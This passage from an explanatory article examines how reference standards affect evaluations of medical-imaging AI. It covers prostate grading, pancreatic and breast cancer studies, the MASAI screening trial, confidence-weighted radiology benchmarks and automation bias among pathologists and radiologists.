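Five years later, a competition in prostate cancer grading had a much stronger reference. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition, in which 1,010 teams took part and 10,616 biopsies were available for training algorithms. The organisers chose 15 teams' algorithms, ran them on biopsies the developers had never seen, and measured agreement using quadratically weighted kappa.

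| Biopsies | Who set the reference | Algorithms' average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Dutch (5,160) | The hospital's routine reports | |
| Training, Swedish (5,456) | One specialist | |
| Test, Dutch (333) | Three specialists, by consensus | 0.931, with the Swedish biopsies below |
| Test, Swedish (212) | Four specialists | |
| Test from other laboratories, US (741) | Two of six specialists, with a third if they disagreed | 0.862 |
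| Test from another laboratory, Swedish (330) | One specialist | 0.868 |

The specialist who graded the last set had also graded the Swedish training biopsies, so algorithms could learn that person's habits and score higher by repeating them. Bulten and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found that the specialist agreed closely with others on a different set. The American figure is better evidence, because none of the six specialists had graded the training biopsies.

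The choice of panel also mattered less than it did for lung nodules. When European specialists graded American biopsies, their majority vote had a kappa of 0.939 with the American panel's reference. When American specialists graded European biopsies, the kappa was 0.943. Prostate specialists evidently share more criteria than CheXNet's radiologists did.

On 70 Dutch cases, the algorithms agreed with the specialists more closely (kappa 0.876) than 13 general pathologists from eight countries did (0.765). On 237 American cases, the algorithms had a kappa of 0.828 with the specialists and 20 American general pathologists had 0.820, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

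The kappas are similar, but the algorithms and pathologists make different mistakes. On the American cases, a typical algorithm found 96.4% of the biopsies with cancer and cleared 75.0% of the benign ones. A typical pathologist found 91.9% and cleared 95.0%. Most of the algorithms' false alarms were benign biopsies that they placed in grade group 1, the mildest cancer. On a six-step scale from benign to grade group 5, quadratic weighting counts this mistake as 1 point out of a possible 25, the same as confusing groups 4 and 5, although it would matter much more to a patient. Across all 741 American biopsies, the typical algorithm called about 63 of the 254 benign ones cancer.

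The American specialists could also use special stains to identify tumour, so the finding that algorithms missed fewer cancers rests on more than opinions about the same image. The grades rest only on such opinions, and Bulten and colleagues did not compare them with the patients' outcomes.

Several leading teams treated the pathologists' grades as unreliable during training. Their software found biopsies whose grade differed greatly from the model's prediction, then dropped or relabelled them. This can remove careless mistakes, but also unusual grades that were right.

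### Comparisons since 2025

The strongest recent comparisons in radiology use a reference standard that does not come from reading the image. The PANORAMA study, reported in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), tested an AI system on CT scans from patients whose cancer status was known from tissue or at least three years of follow-up. In a subset of 391 patients, 144 with cancer, the area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for the system and 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries.

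The radiologists' opinions did not determine which patients were counted as having cancer, so the system cannot have outperformed them by sharing their habits. But 37% of the patients in the test set had pancreatic cancer, far more than radiologists see in routine practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* points out that this controlled study does not show whether using the system leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

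An independent reference also lets investigators study what AI systems and readers each miss. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which a commercial AI system and radiologists had disagreed. Tissue or at least a year of follow-up had established the diagnoses. The system had missed 15 of the cancers, with a median size of 9 mm, and radiologists had missed the other 11, with a median size of 21 mm.

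In pathology, the usual reference is still other pathologists, as in PathAI's HER2 study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of PulmoFoundation, a general model of lung tissue adapted to several diagnostic tasks. Pathologists read cases with and without its help, in a randomly assigned order. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 4,804 (91%) were correct, including 477 that the pathologist got wrong without help. "Correct" here probably means agreement with other pathologists, because a tissue diagnosis normally comes from a pathologist, who may have had extra stains.

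*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc has studied its experimental system for drafting whole reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Subspecialist radiologists judged the reports without knowing which ones the system had helped to write. This keeps their attitude to AI from affecting the result, but the reference standard is again a reader's opinion, so a finding that both the report and the judge overlooked would not count as an error.

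General-purpose AI models, which anyone can use, have quickly become better at reading scans. Radiology's Last Exam is a set of deliberately difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025, the best model was right on about 30% of the cases in its first version, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In 2026, 16 models and a panel of radiologists were compared on the 200 cases of a second version. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

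The second version's main score also takes confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full marks, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore get very different scores. Suppose that each diagnoses 100 of the 200 cases correctly, and that a fully confident answer earns 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. If one system is fully confident every time, it scores zero. If the other is fully confident on the 100 it gets right and answers "I don't know" on the rest, it scores 1,000. A hospital would rather have the second system, because its staff would know which cases to read themselves.

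### A trial that counts later cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with standard double reading or with AI support. It compared the two methods without determining which reader was right about any particular mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

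The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The first two rows of the table follow from the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
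| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that test. A news report on ecancer says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

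The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031) and came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 76 more of these but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected for at least two years under standard reading. Some would have appeared at a later screening, so finding them early is useful. Others may be overdiagnosis. Longer follow-up could distinguish the two.

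An agreement study could not have produced this result. If the software and both radiologists call a mammogram normal but the woman has cancer, an agreement study records three matching answers, while MASAI counts the cancer when she is diagnosed. Pathologists still diagnosed the cancers, but from tissue, and any mistakes they made should have affected both groups alike.

MASAI also tested the software and radiologists working together. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less screen reading with no more false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. An accuracy score for the software alone cannot show whether radiologists will act on its marks, or whether one reader is enough for mammograms it rates low-risk. However, the trial covers one country's screening programme, and the published results do not include deaths.

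### Advice changes readings

In many hospitals, the reader sees the AI system's answer before giving a final opinion. Readers can then agree more, either because each becomes more accurate or because they all move towards the same suggestion.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this movement. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI system's estimate. The reference came from public collections in which annotators had marked individual cells and at least one expert pathologist had reportedly checked the marks.

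The system's advice reduced experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the system's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases but abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (7% of all assisted estimates), which the researchers call automation bias.

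Some of the 38 experts' reversals may be ordinary intra-reader variability. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and the study had no second unaided reading for comparison.

The evidence for anchoring, a pull towards a number already in view, is stronger. In the researchers' statistical model, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the system's. Applying these weights to an image that is really 50% tumour shows what happens to two experts whose own estimates are 40% and 60%:

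| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points |
| System estimates 50% | 44% | 55% | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| System estimates 80% | 57% | 68% | 11 points | 13 points |

The system almost halves the disagreement whether it is right or wrong, so an investigator who measured only agreement would report the same improvement in the last two rows.

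Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the system from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful reversals did not become more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were further from the reference (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure). More experienced experts relied on the system less. Expertise also seemed to protect readers in a South Korean study of language models that explain their suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that good explanations led readers to accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice.

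Harmful reversals were much rarer in the PulmoFoundation trial. Pathologists gave 460 wrong diagnoses with the system's help, and 93 of these matched a wrong answer from the system. The pathologist had been right without help in only 12 of those 93 cases. The two studies' rates are hard to compare because Rosbach's study used percentages near a cut-off, while the PulmoFoundation trial used diagnoses. Rosbach's system also made substantial errors on about half of the images, which gave it more chances to mislead.

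### Second readers who know the first was AI

Readers may respond differently to an opinion if they know where it came from. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A commercial AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told these four whether the first reader was a person or AI. The reference standard was tissue or two years of normal follow-up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI system.

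| First reader | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1,314 readings) | 1,246 | 68 |
| Wrong (446 readings) | 213 | 233 |

Second readers were right 95% of the time after a correct first reading and 48% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this gap arises because a case that misleads one reader is likely to mislead another. Still, the first reader had already made 233 of the 301 final errors.

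When the first reader was AI, second readers corrected its errors in 19.1% of cases if they knew it was AI and 13.6% if they did not (P = 0.029). Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the system as when it came from a colleague. Knowing that the advice came from software therefore made these radiologists more sceptical. The result may not apply elsewhere, because there were only four second readers and all of them had read a summary of the system's typical mistakes.

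This scepticism did not make up for the system's false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Second readers dismissed 29 of the 46 harmless coarse calcifications that the system had marked (63%), but only 9 of the 42 benign masses (21%), which looked more like cancer.

### AI-assisted readings as a reference standard

Readings made with an AI system's help are a poor reference for testing that system, as are readings by a panel that has seen the system's answers. If investigators used the assisted diagnoses from the PulmoFoundation trial as the reference standard, the 93 wrong answers that pathologists shared with the system would count as correct.

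A reference standard set by readers who used one AI system also lowers the scores of competing systems. Suppose systems A and B each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but on different cases. Readers who use A accept 30 of its mistakes and get everything else right. Measured against their readings, A scores 93%. B scores 87%, because its correct answers on those 30 cases now count as wrong. A hospital would see a six-point difference between two equally accurate systems.

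As hospitals adopt AI, it will become harder to keep its output out of the reference standard. Developers often take labels from routine reports, as happened with CheXNet's training data. If software drafted some of those reports, a later system will learn to repeat the software's mistakes, and a test on reports from the same archive will count those mistakes as correct. Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording which reports had AI help and, for a sample of cases, saving the reader's opinion before showing the AI system's answer.

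Even unaided readings may change once doctors are used to AI. The Decoder describes a Polish observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had regularly worked with it. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall, and colonoscopy differs from reading a slide or a scan. Still, investigators who want an independent panel should ask its members how often they use AI at work.
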